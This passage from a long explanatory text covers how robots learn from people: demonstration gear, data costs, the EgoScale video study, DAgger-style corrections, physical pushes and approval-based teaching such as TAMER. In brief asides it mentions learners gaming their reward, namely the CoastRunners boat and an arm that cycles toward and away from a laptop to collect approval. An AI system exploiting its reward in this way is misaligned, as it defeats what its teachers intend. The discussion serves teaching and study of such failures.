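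Gloves and exoskeletons extend the idea to the whole hand. The start-up Sunday Robotics has people do real chores in 400-dollar gloves that match the mechanical hands of its robot, Memo. Jacobs reports in *The age of household robots might finally be here* that the gloves measure grip strength as well as finger placement and movement. Chen found in *Take Ten-Thousand*, a report on the Chinese data industry, that exoskeletons were often too rigid or heavy for fine finger movements, so the simple gripper remained the easiest hand to train. Gloves and exoskeletons made to fit one robot hand may also be less useful for the next model.

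The cheapest equipment is a camera on the teacher's head. She does ordinary work with her own hands, and software later estimates the position of her wrists and fingers from the video. The positions of fingers hidden behind a mug are guesses. Better cameras reduce the guessing. In *EgoDex* (2025), Hoque, Huang and colleagues at Apple used the company's Vision Pro headset, which tracks every joint of both hands during recording, to collect 829 hours of people doing 194 tabletop tasks. But no camera measures how hard a hand squeezes. For this reason Albert Causo, who runs a robotics company in Singapore, argues in *Why the robot data gold rush is on borrowed time* (The Business Times) that an hour of raw first-person video may contain five usable minutes or less. He thinks sight mostly helps a robot find the object, approach it and check whether the task is complete.

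### Skills that resist demonstration

The humanoid in *EgoScale*, a 2026 paper by Zheng, Niu and colleagues at Nvidia and two American universities, has seven joints in each arm and 22 in each hand, or 58 to control at once. A person with a two-axis joystick would have to switch between 29 settings to control them all. Early teleoperators avoided this difficulty by using grippers. Chen reports that most of their data came from grippers that could only open or close, because folding a shirt or cutting an apple was too complex to do by remote control. A teacher wearing sensor gloves can move all her fingers together, and Zheng and colleagues controlled their robot with such gloves and wrist trackers.

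Gloves do not solve the problem that the teacher's hand differs from the robot's. The robot's fingers have different lengths and bend at different places, so they cannot take exactly the same pose, and software has to choose the nearest equivalent. Zheng and colleagues tested how much this choice matters by training on human video with three descriptions of the hand. When they recorded only wrist movement, the robot did poorly on every task, holding tools too weakly or closing its hand too soon. Recording fingertip positions helped with some tasks, but small errors in those positions could produce implausible joint angles, and the robot lost its grip on cards and bottle caps. Converting the whole hand pose into robot joint angles before training gave the most consistent results. This still requires a robot with something like a human hand. If the robot has four legs or a suction cup, the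 teacher may have no corresponding movement to convert.

Potter notes that teleoperators often get no tactile feedback from the object, which makes their recordings a poor guide to delicate handling. A person plugging in a cable by hand feels the plug catch on the rim of the socket and shifts it slightly, while a teleoperator sees only that the plug has stopped. She can still do the job by watching closely and going slowly, but her demonstration then teaches a hesitant method that relies on sight, whereas people do the task quickly by feel. Companies still pay for such data. *The robot puppeteers of Silicon Valley* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes an operator at a California test site who spent the day inserting cables into penny-sized sockets with a pair of robot arms.

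Speed and balance make control harder, because a robot that starts to tip may hit the floor before its operator has seen the tilt on a screen and reacted. She can feel only her own balance, not the robot's. If she stumbles, a robot that copies her has to make the same stumble with a different weight and different legs. Potter also mentions accidents in which an operator forgets that she is controlling a robot and makes a sudden movement that it cannot handle. Nobody can demonstrate some acrobatics at all, so researchers taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by comparing its attempts.

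The teacher's body may also be an obstacle. A person with paralysis or a strong tremor may benefit more than anyone from a robot arm that feeds her or scratches an itch, but she may be unable to guide the arm, wear the gloves or do the task in front of a camera. A chin-operated joystick gives her some control, but she has to keep switching which of the arm's movements it controls. An able-bodied helper could demonstrate instead, but the robot would then learn the helper's idea of how fast a spoon should approach someone's mouth.

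### Why robots learn to walk in simulation

Nearly every company now building a humanoid teaches it to walk without a human example, because demonstration is badly suited to teaching balance. The newsletter Understanding AI describes how Figure did this in 2025. Engineers built a copy of the robot in a physics simulator and let it try to walk millions of times, with a program scoring every attempt. Figure said this gave the robot years of simulated experience in a few hours. The policy then worked on the physical robot. Another company, Skild, trained a policy for the equivalent of 1,000 years, and it could still control a four-legged robot after engineers sawed the robot's legs in half.

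Walking suits a written reward for several reasons. A designer can compute forward speed, uprightness and effort from the simulator's state, and these cover most of what people want from a walk, though not all, as the flailing humanoids in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* showed. An early policy that staggers half a metre before falling already gets more reward than one that drops on the spot, so the learner can improve from the start. Falls do no damage in a simulator. The contact between a foot and the ground is simple enough to simulate fairly well, and developers can vary the terrain thousands of times to make the policy robust to the simulator's errors.

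Handling objects has few of these advantages. A robot hand that moves at random could try millions of times to hammer in a nail and never succeed. Understanding AI describes a 2017 study of this task in simulation. With a reward for success alone, the robot never learned. With additional rewards for intermediate steps, it learned after 50 hours of training but held the hammer awkwardly. With 25 human demonstrations, it needed about six hours and used a better technique. If each demonstration took a minute, 25 minutes of teaching saved about 44 hours of training. The demonstrations also spared an expert from designing the intermediate rewards, a kind of work that participants in Booth and colleagues' study found hard even with four numbers to choose.

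The grip was also awkward because the simulator did not reproduce friction exactly, so a grip that would probably fail with a real hammer could work there. Cloth, liquids and tight insertions are even harder to simulate. The Allen Institute for AI has tried to make up for inaccurate simulation by varying the training data widely. Its researchers used programs to generate 5,704 hours of robot movement across 94,200 simulated environments, with no human teacher. A real robot trained on this data could do things like put an apple on a plate. The researchers used only rigid and hinged objects and left cloth, food and insertion as open problems. Skild's chief executive expects enough variety to solve these too, but most of the experts who spoke to Understanding AI were less optimistic about simulation.

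A single robot can combine the two approaches. When Zheng and colleagues tried their method on a Unitree G1, a smaller humanoid, the policy they had trained on human movement controlled only the upper body, and a separately trained policy handled balance and walking.

### The working day of a demonstrator

Large numbers of people therefore give demonstrations. By the end of June 2026 China had opened more than 70 training grounds for robots and was planning or building over 40 more, according to Xinhua's *China rolls out AI "classrooms" to fuel humanoid robot boom* (2026). The work resembles that on an assembly line. One employee of Encord, the company behind the Californian test site, can spend eight hours a day making robot arms pour the same pot of coffee into the same mug. After each pour he checks for spills and pours the coffee back by hand. He told the Los Angeles Times that the repetition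 can cause discomfort. A Beijing researcher whom Chen interviewed said that teleoperators often suffered from fatigue and joint pain after hours of slow movements.

Much of this effort produces no usable data. The man at Encord deletes an attempt when the coffee spills, and counts a recording as bad if it has more than three mistakes in a row within 15 seconds. The Wuhan trainer with the motion-capture suit gets about three and a half hours of usable data from an eight-hour day. His centre as a whole seems to do worse. Emirates247's *China Bets On 'Data Farms' To Win Humanoid Robot Race* (2026) reports that its 70 trainers, working eight-hour shifts with 46 robots, produce about 100 usable hours a day, or less than an hour and a half each. Trainers outnumber robots, so some may have to wait or share, and reviewers may reject recordings that the trainers thought were good.

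Practice makes demonstrating much faster. Mint's *Workers in China are teaching robots everyday chores* relays a Reuters report that beginners sometimes need 300 attempts to produce one usable movement, while experienced trainers may need 50. If each attempt takes half a minute, those totals come to two and a half hours for the beginner and 25 minutes for the experienced trainer. Training a new teleoperator therefore costs employers a considerable amount, which they lose whenever one leaves. According to the same article, many workers in one data-collection programme, which paid 120 yuan (about 18 dollars) for a day shift, quit within weeks.

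Quotas can spoil the data. Ginger River Review's *The People Teaching China's Robots to Work* translates a journalist's account of a casual job collecting data with electrodes on his fingers and forearm. He had to imitate videos of simple movements, such as squeezing a toothpaste tube with three fingers at a tilt of 45 degrees. A valid record was two minutes of one movement with a signal-quality score of at least 90, and 155 records earned 180 yuan, about 27 dollars. The recordings alone took over five hours. He also had to take the armband off and put it back on after every five repetitions because sweat disturbed the signal. A supervisor called out slow workers by name.

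After three or four hours the journalist's shoulders ached and he became careless. An electrode slipped off his thumb, but his score stayed good. The man next to him, who ranked in the top three, had lost the sensor from his index finger and was doing one repetition instead of the two required by the video. Soon the journalist too was lifting a bottle a centimetre and putting it back instead of moving it sideways. The check evidently measured the signal, not the movement, so the workers did what earned a good score, much like the boat in CoastRunners. This is worse for the learner than random slips, because if most workers take the same short cut, more recordings only make the short cut look like the task.

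Filming at home is physically easier but harder to supervise. In *How filming your chores could train the android butlers of the future*, Yang (2026) describes contractors for the Californian company Micro1, who strap a camera to their heads and submit at least ten hours a week of cooking, cleaning or gardening. They need little more than a page of instructions. Yet the founder of another such company, Objectways, finds only about half the submitted footage usable.

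### How much there is, and what an hour costs

Recordings of robots are still scarce. The largest open dataset of robots performing tasks, ABC-130K, contains 3,500 hours, according to Understanding AI. Devices that need no robot have produced far more. Chen reports that 1,000 workers at the American company Generalist AI collected over 250,000 hours within six months, using hand devices that move like the robot's gripper. That is about ten hours per worker per week. Micro1 receives more than 160,000 hours of household video a month from about 4,000 people in 71 countries. The Chinese retailer JD.com aims to collect 10 million hours by 2028 and has signed up over 100,000 residents of one city.

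Published research datasets are smaller. *Not All Actions Are Equal* (2026) lists EgoVerse, a collaborative collection of first-person video, at 1,362 hours. Totals for the whole field depend heavily on which data are counted. Gasgoo's *Tech Giants Turn to “Crowdsourced Data Collection” to Train Robots* cites an industry estimate of about 500,000 hours of high-quality real-world data, while Yicai Global's *Embodied AI Adopts New Training Data Model* says that a single dataset of human activity can now reach that size. Micro1 alone would collect more than that in little over three months, including the half that is later discarded for poor quality.

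Prices vary just as widely, partly because people define an hour differently. The table uses an exchange rate of about 6.7 yuan to the dollar. The wage for work with a hand-held gripper comes from The Standard's *China's embodied AI boom fuels demand for human collected training data*. The market price of raw video comes from The Business Times' *机器人数据淘金热为何时日无多*, the longer Chinese version of the article that quotes Causo.

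| What the money pays for | Amount per hour | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Data from people driving robot arms, price to the client | up to $1,000 | Los Angeles Times |
| Wage for work with a hand-held gripper, China | about 20 yuan ($3) | The Standard |
| Wage for filming chores, depending on the region | $5 to $20 | Yang |
| Raw first-person video, market price | $2 to $3, down from $6 to $10 a year earlier | The Business Times |
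| Capturing raw first-person video, China | about 100 yuan ($15) | Chen |
| Producing usable first-person video, China | 500 to 700 yuan ($75 to $105) | Chen |

Nobody can stay in business selling recordings for 3 dollars if they cost 15 to make, so the market price must reflect cheaper places or less demanding orders. In Jakarta, a worker who films five or six hours of her normal job each day can earn up to 187 dollars a month, or about a dollar and a half per hour of film if she works 22 days. Both of Chen's figures come from one unnamed industry expert.

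His claim that a usable hour costs five to seven times as much as a raw one is plausible, though. Someone has to cut the video, label the objects and movements, hide faces and convert the result into a format that a learner can use. The price also has to cover wasted footage. If half the film is usable, as at Objectways, one good hour takes two raw ones, or 200 yuan, which leaves 300 to 500 yuan for processing. If only five minutes of each hour are usable, as Causo says, one good hour takes twelve raw ones, or 1,200 yuan before any processing. He and Chen's expert must therefore be describing different products. Causo is asking what video can teach about touch, and the expert apparently means footage that a buyer will accept.

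Vendors often cannot spread the processing cost over several customers. Buyers may specify the lighting, the background and even the movements, and according to EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* (2026), which relays Chen's report, exclusive terms for tailored footage can prevent the vendor from reselling it.

Much of the expense of teleoperation is equipment. Chen says a set costs up to hundreds of thousands of yuan. The Wuhan centre with 70 trainers cost 200 million yuan, or 29 million dollars. If it runs 250 days a year for five years at its present 100 usable hours a day, the building and robots add 1,600 yuan, or over 230 dollars, to the cost of each usable hour before wages. Encord's price of up to 1,000 dollars seems less extravagant compared with that figure than with a 3-dollar wage. Some companies save on labour by using operators in other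 countries. Tutor Intelligence runs 100 robots in Massachusetts with a team that is mostly in Mexico and the Philippines.

The cost of teaching a skill depends on how many hours of demonstration it needs, and estimates are very rough. Gasgoo's industry sources say a single skill of deliverable quality takes 2,000 to 5,000 hours, which would cost 2 to 5 million dollars at Encord's top price. Some hours are more useful than others, however. Michael Cho, whose company makes cameras for first-person video, told The Business Times that a worker who repeats one motion on an assembly line may have little new to record after a few days. Similarly, Zheng and colleagues cite research which found that a policy works better in new situations when it is trained on a wider variety of places and objects, while more demonstrations of the same thing soon stop helping. A hundred hours of demonstration should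 therefore be more useful if they are spread evenly across a hundred kitchens than if they are all recorded in one.

### How much robot data can video replace?

An hour of usable video costs perhaps a tenth as much as an hour of teleoperation, so it matters a great deal whether video can replace teleoperation. In *EgoScale*, the most thorough test so far, Zheng and colleagues trained a policy in three stages.

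In the first, it learned from 20,854 hours of first-person video, most of it from ordinary places such as homes, shops and workshops, with EgoDex added for its accurate hand tracking. Software estimated the wearer's wrist movements and converted each hand's pose into angles for the robot hand's 22 joints. The policy learned to predict these movements from the image and a description of the task, which is in effect behavioural cloning of people.

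The second stage connected the predictions to a real robot. For each of 344 tabletop tasks, the researchers recorded about 30 human demonstrations and five by teleoperation, using the same cameras and gloves for both. The recordings totaled about 50 hours of human demonstrations and four hours of teleoperation. In the third stage, the researchers trained the policy on each test task, usually with 100 teleoperated demonstrations. The five test tasks were rolling up a shirt, sorting cards, moving fruit with tongs, unscrewing bottle caps and transferring liquid with a syringe.

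To isolate the effect of video, Zheng and colleagues left out the second stage and varied the amount of film in the first. With 1,000 hours, the robot's average score for completing the tasks was 0.30 out of 1. With 20,000 hours it was 0.71. The error in predicting human movement on new video fell just as steadily, and the paper fits it with

error = 0.024 − 0.003 × ln(D)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The paper defines D as the number of hours, but the formula would then give a negative error above about 3,000 hours, which is impossible for an average of squares. D presumably counts thousands of hours. On that reading, the error falls from 0.024 to 0.015 over the range tested, and each doubling of the video removes about 0.002. The practical meaning is that progress gets more expensive. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 hours takes 1,000 more hours of somebody's chores, and the same improvement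 from 10,000 takes another 10,000.

The robot's score rose by an average of 0.095 each time the hours of film doubled. At that rate, it would reach 1 after about three more doublings, at some 160,000 hours, which is what Micro1 takes in each month. Zheng and colleagues sensibly decline to extrapolate, since scores tend to flatten as they approach their maximum and the last failures may well depend on force, which film doesn't record.

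Every robot in this comparison had also learned from teleoperated demonstrations of the test task, so the experiment measures how much video adds to a fixed amount of robot data. Another experiment comes closer to measuring how well video can replace robot data. For two tasks absent from the second stage, folding a shirt and unscrewing water bottles, the researchers gave the policy one robot demonstration each (one per bottle in the second task) and 100 human demonstrations recorded with the matching equipment. The policy scored 0.88 on the shirt and 0.55 on the bottles. Policies that had skipped either the large video collection or the second stage failed.

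Demonstrations by people in gloves replaced 99 of 100 robot demonstrations, after very broad preparation. The second stage had included other kinds of folding, which must have helped with the shirt. The paper reports 0.88 as a success rate, but its appendix describes a score for this task that gives partial credit for each sleeve. The failures were mostly incomplete folds. There were few trials, typically ten for each of two trained policies, and all of them took place at a table, with the large robot's base and torso fixed.

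The paper concludes that human video amplifies robot data and does not replace it. At Chen's figures, 20,854 usable hours of video would cost roughly 1.5 to 2.2 million dollars, against 21 million for the same number of hours at Encord's top price. The four hours of robot data in the second stage would cost about 4,000 dollars at that price. They are a tiny part of the total, but the one-demonstration results depended on them. A laboratory that already has the video, or can download a policy trained on it, needs to pay only for the robot data.

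This may not carry over from a table to an unfamiliar house. Alan Fern, a robotics professor at Oregon State University, said in an article on Scroll.in that there was not yet enough evidence of what teleoperation and first-person video could produce. Reliability is a problem even for familiar chores. The research chairman of the International Federation of Robotics told Yang that robots typically succeed in 70 or 80 per cent of attempts to fold a T-shirt, while factory robots complete their tasks 99.9 per cent of the time. Encord expects humanoids to still need remote operators to take over when something goes wrong, and it plans to open a centre for these operators at its Californian site.

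## Correcting the learner while it acts

A robot could learn from the remote operators who rescue it. Their rescues would supply the examples of recovery that ordinary demonstrations lack.

### Labelling the learner's own mistakes

DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, collects such examples in rounds:

1. The teacher demonstrates the task, and the learner clones her.
2. The learner attempts the task with its current policy, while a program records the states it reaches.
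3. The teacher labels each of these states with the action she would have taken there.
4. The program adds the new pairs to all the earlier ones and trains a new policy on the whole collection.

Steps 2 to 4 then repeat. In the simplest version, the teacher's labels have no effect on the attempt in progress. If the arm drifts towards the laptop, it keeps drifting, and the mug's owner labels every moment of the drift with the movement that would have brought it back.

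Ross and colleagues prove that after enough rounds, one of the policies satisfies

expected cost of the learner ≤ expected cost of the teacher + uTε + a constant

Here ε is the error rate of the best single policy on the states that the learners reached, and u is the most steps that one wrong action can lose if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the cloning bound allowed 10 lost steps. If a mistake loses only the step on which it happens, u is 1 and uTε is 0.1. If the teacher needs five steps to recover, u is 5 and uTε is 0.5. If the first mistake knocks the mug over and nobody can recover, u is about 100 and uTε is about 10, which is no better than cloning.

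The comparison makes DAgger look slightly better than it is. The constant does not grow with the length of the task, but it may well exceed 0.1. The two error rates also refer to different states, and the teacher's actions may be harder to predict in the states a clumsy learner gets into. The number of rounds has to grow roughly in proportion to uT. The proof also assumes a bowl-shaped loss, which neural networks generally do not have.

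In practice, far fewer rounds can be enough. Ross and colleagues had a person teach a program to steer a kart in a racing game whose track floats in space. Extra laps of ordinary demonstration did not help because they were nearly all alike. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off after five rounds of one lap each, and never after 15. A lap gave about 1,000 images at five per second, so labelling 15 laps at game speed would take about 50 minutes.

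They also tested DAgger on Super Mario Bros., where the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching them, so it never showed how to get past one from close up. The expert was a planning program, which could label thousands of states without getting tired or confused.

### Why people label badly

A person steering a car feels it respond and adjusts. In DAgger, the teacher indicates how far she would turn the wheel, but the car does not respond to her. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) point out in *HG-DAgger* that people rely on this feedback to control a system well. Some versions of DAgger carry out the teacher's action at random moments, but this makes the controls seem delayed. People are sensitive to such delays and may change how they steer, which corrupts the labels.

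*Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (Laskey, Chuck and colleagues, 2016) compared two ways of teaching a robot arm to push one object clear of a cluster of four. The arm could only rotate and extend. Ten students familiar with robotics each drove it through 20 demonstrations with a game controller. Each student then taught it both ways, in balanced order. One way was to give 40 more demonstrations. The other was two rounds of DAgger, with 20 robot attempts per round, in which the students watched the attempts on video at half speed and used a mouse to indicate what the robot should have done.

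Policies trained on 60 demonstrations succeeded about 60 per cent of the time, against 40 per cent for those trained partly on labels. To find out why, the researchers had five of the students drive the arm again and then label movements with the mouse. The correlation between their driving and their labels was 0.60 for rotation and only 0.22 for extension. The labels were also harder to learn from because the half-trained robot got into odd positions, some of which required it to back out or turn sharply.

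The study was a pilot with one simple task, and more rounds might have helped DAgger. It also compared the methods on equal numbers of attempts. Labelling a half-speed video takes at least twice as long as the attempt, so DAgger could have done worse in a comparison by the teacher's time.

Even when the teacher's labels are perfect, DAgger may not improve on cloning enough to justify the extra work. Laskey and colleagues compared the two methods in 100 random grid worlds, using a computed teacher that made no mistakes. DAgger clearly beat cloning when the learner was a simple linear model, but the two methods did equally well when the learner was a large decision tree that could represent the teacher's policy. The kart's controller was also linear, so some of DAgger's early success may have come from the limitations of the learners.

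### Taking over the controls

People find it easier to take control than to label. In HG-DAgger (HG means "human-gated"), the learner drives until the teacher thinks it has got into trouble. She then takes over, brings it back to safety and returns control when she chooses. The program records her actions only while she is driving, so every label comes from a movement whose effect she could feel.

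Kelly and colleagues tested this on a two-lane road with stationary cars to weave between. All the policies began with 10,000 recorded steps of human driving, followed by up to five rounds of 2,000 more. The human-gated learner needed fewer steps in its last round because by then the driver rarely had to take over. In simulation it left the road and hit cars less often than the alternatives, and DAgger became unstable in later rounds.

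The researchers also used a real car, with simulated obstacles and a safety driver. The cloned policy collided once and left the road six times, the DAgger policy collided once and left the road once, and the human-gated policy did neither. Kelly and colleagues warn that there was too little driving for these counts to be more than suggestive. They also exclude tasks where a person cannot recognise danger and react quickly.

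The timing of a driver's interventions also provides information. The policy in this study was a group of neural networks, and the researchers measured its uncertainty by how much the networks disagreed. They set a threshold at the level of uncertainty typical of the driver's interventions late in training. In simulation, collisions were 12 times rarer when the car started from a state below the threshold than from one above it. A robot could therefore ask for help when its uncertainty is high, and the person would not have to watch all the time.

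### When the robot asks for help

*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) presents a system that calls a person in two kinds of state. The first is unfamiliar states, which it detects by disagreement among five networks. The second is familiar but risky states, where the robot's estimated chance of finishing the task is low. For example, a robot that feeds someone may have seen the last few centimetres before the mouth many times, but small errors there still matter.

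The person chooses how often the robot should call for help, such as on 1 per cent of steps, and the program sets its thresholds so that about that share of past states would have triggered a call. She keeps control until the robot's proposed action is close to hers and its estimated risk is below the median. These stricter conditions make each intervention longer but keep her from being called back a moment later.

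That matters because an interruption has a price of its own. Hoque and colleagues define the burden on the supervisor as

burden = number of interruptions × (steps lost in switching + steps of help per interruption)

In a simulated task of picking up a ring and threading it over a peg, several methods were each trained for 10,000 steps. SafeDAgger, an older method that requests help when it predicts that the robot's action will differ from the person's, interrupted the person 334 times for 1,540 steps of help. ThriftyDAgger interrupted 84 times for 4,153 steps. If switching took no time, SafeDAgger would take up much less of the person's time. The two methods are equal when each interruption takes about ten extra steps' worth of time, and beyond that ThriftyDAgger takes less.

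After training, ThriftyDAgger's policy succeeded without help in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 57 for HG-DAgger and 24 each for SafeDAgger and cloning. Hoque and colleagues take this as a sign that the program chose when to get help at least as well as an expert did. But HG-DAgger's supervisor gave only 1,705 steps of help. ThriftyDAgger had well over twice as much new human data to learn from, which may explain some of its lead.

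A stronger argument for letting the robot ask for help comes from a study in which ten people each supervised three simulated robots. Between requests for help, they played a card-matching memory game, which stood in for other work. With HG-DAgger, they had to watch all three robots and could not play. The table gives averages for sessions of 350 steps. It includes LazyDAgger, a version of SafeDAgger with longer interventions.

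| Method | Interruptions or takeovers | Steps of human help | Tasks the robots completed | Card pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 198 | 5.1 | no time to play |
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 234 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 220 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 179 | 9.2 | 33.0 |

Participants reported less frustration and mental load with ThriftyDAgger and LazyDAgger than with SafeDAgger and HG-DAgger. Hoque and colleagues suspect that people found SafeDAgger's frequent interruptions annoying, and that HG-DAgger was hard because nobody can properly watch three robots at once. Even with the best method, people spent half the session helping, so someone supervising three robots of this quality could do other work only between interventions.

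### A push on the arm

Someone standing next to a robot can correct it by hand, without any controls. For example, if a robot arm is moving a mug toward its owner's laptop, she can push the arm aside. Many robots would give way and then return to their original path when she let go. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey and Bajcsy, 2021) argues that a deliberate push is evidence about what the person wants, so the robot should use it to change how it does the rest of the task.

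The calculation resembles inverse reinforcement learning. Suppose the arm's reward is −1 for each second of travel and nothing for passing over the laptop. It plans an 8-second trip with 1.5 seconds above the keyboard. The owner's push turns this into a 9-second trip that avoids the laptop. Under the current weights the planned trip is better, at −8 against −9, so the weights must be wrong. The learner compares the two trips and moves each weight in proportion to the difference:

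new weight = old weight + step size × (feature on corrected trip − feature on planned trip)

With a step size of 0.4, the weight for travel time goes from −1 to −0.6, and the weight for time above the laptop goes from 0 to −0.6. The corrected trip now scores −5.4 and the planned one −5.7, so the arm goes around the laptop on this trip and on later ones.

But the arm has also learned that the owner minds delay less than it thought, which she may not have meant. Losey and Bajcsy call this unintended learning and try to reduce it, since people's pushes are imprecise. One remedy, which Bajcsy and colleagues proposed in 2018, is to let each push change only one weight. Here a weight of −0.75 for the laptop would be enough to make the arm go around it, without changing the value of time.

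A single push may also be only part of the correction a person intends. She might shove the mug away from the laptop, which brings it close to her colleague's face, and then press it down to a safer height. A learner that interprets the first push alone could conclude that she doesn't mind coffee near faces. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) therefore has the robot consider how several corrections are connected.

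Pushing the robot's arm takes no training with a control device, but the teacher has to be close enough to reach it and strong enough to move it. Spoken corrections avoid both problems, but the learner then has to work out what the words refer to.

### What a few hours of supervision can achieve

HIL-SERL, a Berkeley system that Luo and colleagues published in 2024, combines takeovers with reinforcement learning. A person gives a small set of demonstrations, then watches the robot practise and takes the controls when it gets stuck. A classifier detects from camera images whether the task is done and provides the reward. The robot can therefore improve on the person's technique, which no form of DAgger aims to do. HIL-SERL reached near-perfect success on precise assembly and two-armed tasks after 1 to 2.5 hours of training on each. On average, it succeeded about twice as often as policies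 trained by imitation and worked 1.8 times as fast.

That is far less than the 2,000 to 5,000 hours of demonstration that Gasgoo's industry sources quote for one skill. But a HIL-SERL policy learns one task at one workstation, while a company selling a skill presumably needs it to work in places where the robot wasn't trained.

Physical Intelligence, a Californian robotics company, applied a similar idea to a general-purpose model in November 2025. Its π*0.6 learns first from demonstrations, then from its own attempts, during which operators take over to correct mistakes. A second network estimates how close each attempt is to success. Training labels actions as good or bad according to whether they raised that estimate, except that operators' corrections always count as good. In the company's own tests on some of its hardest tasks, including making espresso and folding laundry, this more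 than doubled the number of successful runs per hour of robot time and roughly halved the failure rate. The results do not measure how much each hour of an operator's attention contributed to the gain.

### When people step in too late or too soon

All these methods assume that people intervene when the robot is about to fail and leave it alone otherwise. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption with 60 people in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*. Each person supervised a robot arm as it placed 64 coloured shapes into matching holes, and could grab the arm and guide it elsewhere. Participants believed that the robot was learning from them, but it followed a fixed plan. The arm headed for the right hole in 75 per cent of trials for half the participants and in 25 per cent for the other half.

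People corrected the good robot earlier than the bad one, although the researchers had expected them to trust the good robot more and correct it later. On ordinary direct paths, people stopped the good robot with 14 per cent of its path still to go and the bad one with only 5 per cent to go. They failed to correct 2.8 per cent of the good robot's mistakes and 11.3 per cent of the bad one's, but they interfered with 9.8 per cent of the good robot's successes and 2.0 per cent of the bad one's. Over 64 trials, this comes to about five missed mistakes and hardly any needless corrections for the bad robot, and almost the reverse for the good one.

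Wang and colleagues suggest that people hold a competent robot to a high standard and give a poor one the benefit of the doubt. Fatigue seems a less likely explanation. The poor robot did need three times as many corrections, but people missed more mistakes in the first half of the session than in the second.

Missed mistakes do more harm than needless corrections. A needless correction still shows a correct way to do the task, but a learner that treats silence as approval will learn from an uncorrected failure as if it were a success. Missed mistakes are most common early in training, when the robot performs badly and most needs the feedback.

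The study also varied how the arm moved. A legible movement exaggerates its direction early so that an observer can tell which hole the robot is aiming for. Legible movement had no significant effect on how accurately supervisors judged the need for a correction, but with only ten people in each combination of skill and movement, the study could have missed a modest benefit.

People who pushed harder tended to make more precise corrections, as designers of learning algorithms often assume, but the relationship was weak. It was weaker for a bad robot with legible movements than for one that took direct paths. Designers should therefore be careful about having a learner treat a forceful push as a precise one.

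If people differ in when they step in, the timing may be worth learning from. Wang (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, used 876 corrections from a dataset of 120 people who had supervised a similar arm. The method turns each correction into many small comparisons. After the intervention, the person's path counts as better than the robot's planned path at matching points. Before the intervention, each moment counts as slightly worse than the previous one, on the assumption that the supervisor's opinion of the robot was falling until she acted.

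The comparisons from after the intervention were particularly good for inferring where the person wanted the shape to go. The comparisons from before it were better for predicting when she would step in, with an average error of about 0.9 seconds, against 1.2 for those from after. A model that combined both did well on both tests, even with people whose corrections were not in its training data. Wang has not yet used the method to control a robot. If it works there, the learner would get more from each correction without extra work for the teacher, who has to choose a moment to intervene anyway.

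### Busy eyes and idle hands

Someone who supervises a learner acts much less than someone who demonstrates, but she has to watch the whole time. On the ring-and-peg task, HG-DAgger's supervisor acted on 17 per cent of the steps and had to watch all of them. Suppose the owner of the mug watches 50 two-minute trips and takes over for the same share of the time. She guides the arm for 17 minutes, slightly less than the 20 minutes that ten full demonstrations would take. But she has to pay attention for an hour and 40 minutes, and she needs a demonstrator's skill with the arm as well as quick reactions. A robot that calls her when it needs help can save her some of that time, provided that it detects its own mistakes and doesn't call every few seconds.

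## Advice: approval, suggested actions and instructions in words

People who can't steer a robot arm well enough to correct it can still tell it when it is doing badly. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, Najar and Chetouani (2020) define advice as teaching that a person can communicate without carrying out the task. The mug's owner presses the red button to judge something the arm has just done. Her suggestion "left here" is about the arm's next movement and makes sense only at one point in one trip. Her instruction to keep the coffee away from the laptop applies to every trip, so she needs to give it only once if the robot can work out what it means.

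### Predicting the teacher's approval

Counting each button press as reward and training the learner to maximise the total is the obvious method, but it can fail in the same way as the boat race. If the owner approves whenever the arm moves away from the laptop, the arm can keep collecting approval by moving towards the laptop and away again. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, cite earlier studies in which learners fell into such cycles.

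Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, avoid the problem with a method called TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). The learner fits a model that predicts how much the teacher would approve of each action in each state, and takes the action with the highest prediction. It does not add up future approval, because an attentive teacher has already considered where an action leads before approving of it. In the simplest case, with a separate prediction for each action, the update is

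new prediction = old prediction + step size × (teacher's signal − old prediction)

If the teacher gives no signal, the prediction stays as it is, since she may have looked away or gone home.

Suppose the arm can go across the laptop or around it, both predictions start at 0, and the step size is 0.5. The arm goes across and the owner presses the button for disapproval (−1), so the prediction for going across falls to −0.5. Going around now has the higher prediction, so the arm takes that route, as she wants. She presses approval after each of the next two trips (+1 each), which raises the prediction for going around to 0.5 and then 0.75.

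A learner can act faster than its human teacher can react. Knox and Stone tested TAMER on Mountain Car, a simulation in which a weak car must rock back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to climb out. The car acts about every 150 milliseconds, while people need at least 200 milliseconds to respond. TAMER therefore spreads the credit from each press over the actions taken 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier. If a press arrives just as an action ends, that action gets no credit, the one before it gets a quarter, and the two before that get three eighths each.

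Knox and Stone also had nine people train agents to play Tetris. According to their instructions for trainers, practice took about 10 minutes and the real session about 15. By their third game, the agents cleared 66 lines per game on average. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm that the researchers tried reached only about 30 after hundreds of games. Approval taught the agents quickly, but only until their trainers ran out of useful criticism. Most trainers stopped by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could get the agent to play any better. Other programs have cleared hundreds of thousands of lines per game after thousands of games of practice.

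### Judging the learner against its own past

TAMER works best if the teacher's standards stay the same, but Knox and Stone suspected that trainers expect more as the learner improves. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this by having people online train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without walking on certain green squares. After each step, participants rated the dog from −50 (punishment) to 50 (praise). On its third walk, every dog took a detour that avoided the green squares but was longer than necessary. Participants whose dog had walked straight through the squares on its first two walks gave the first step of the detour an average of 9.8. Those who had seen the same detour before gave it −18.3, and those who had seen the ideal route gave it −10.8.

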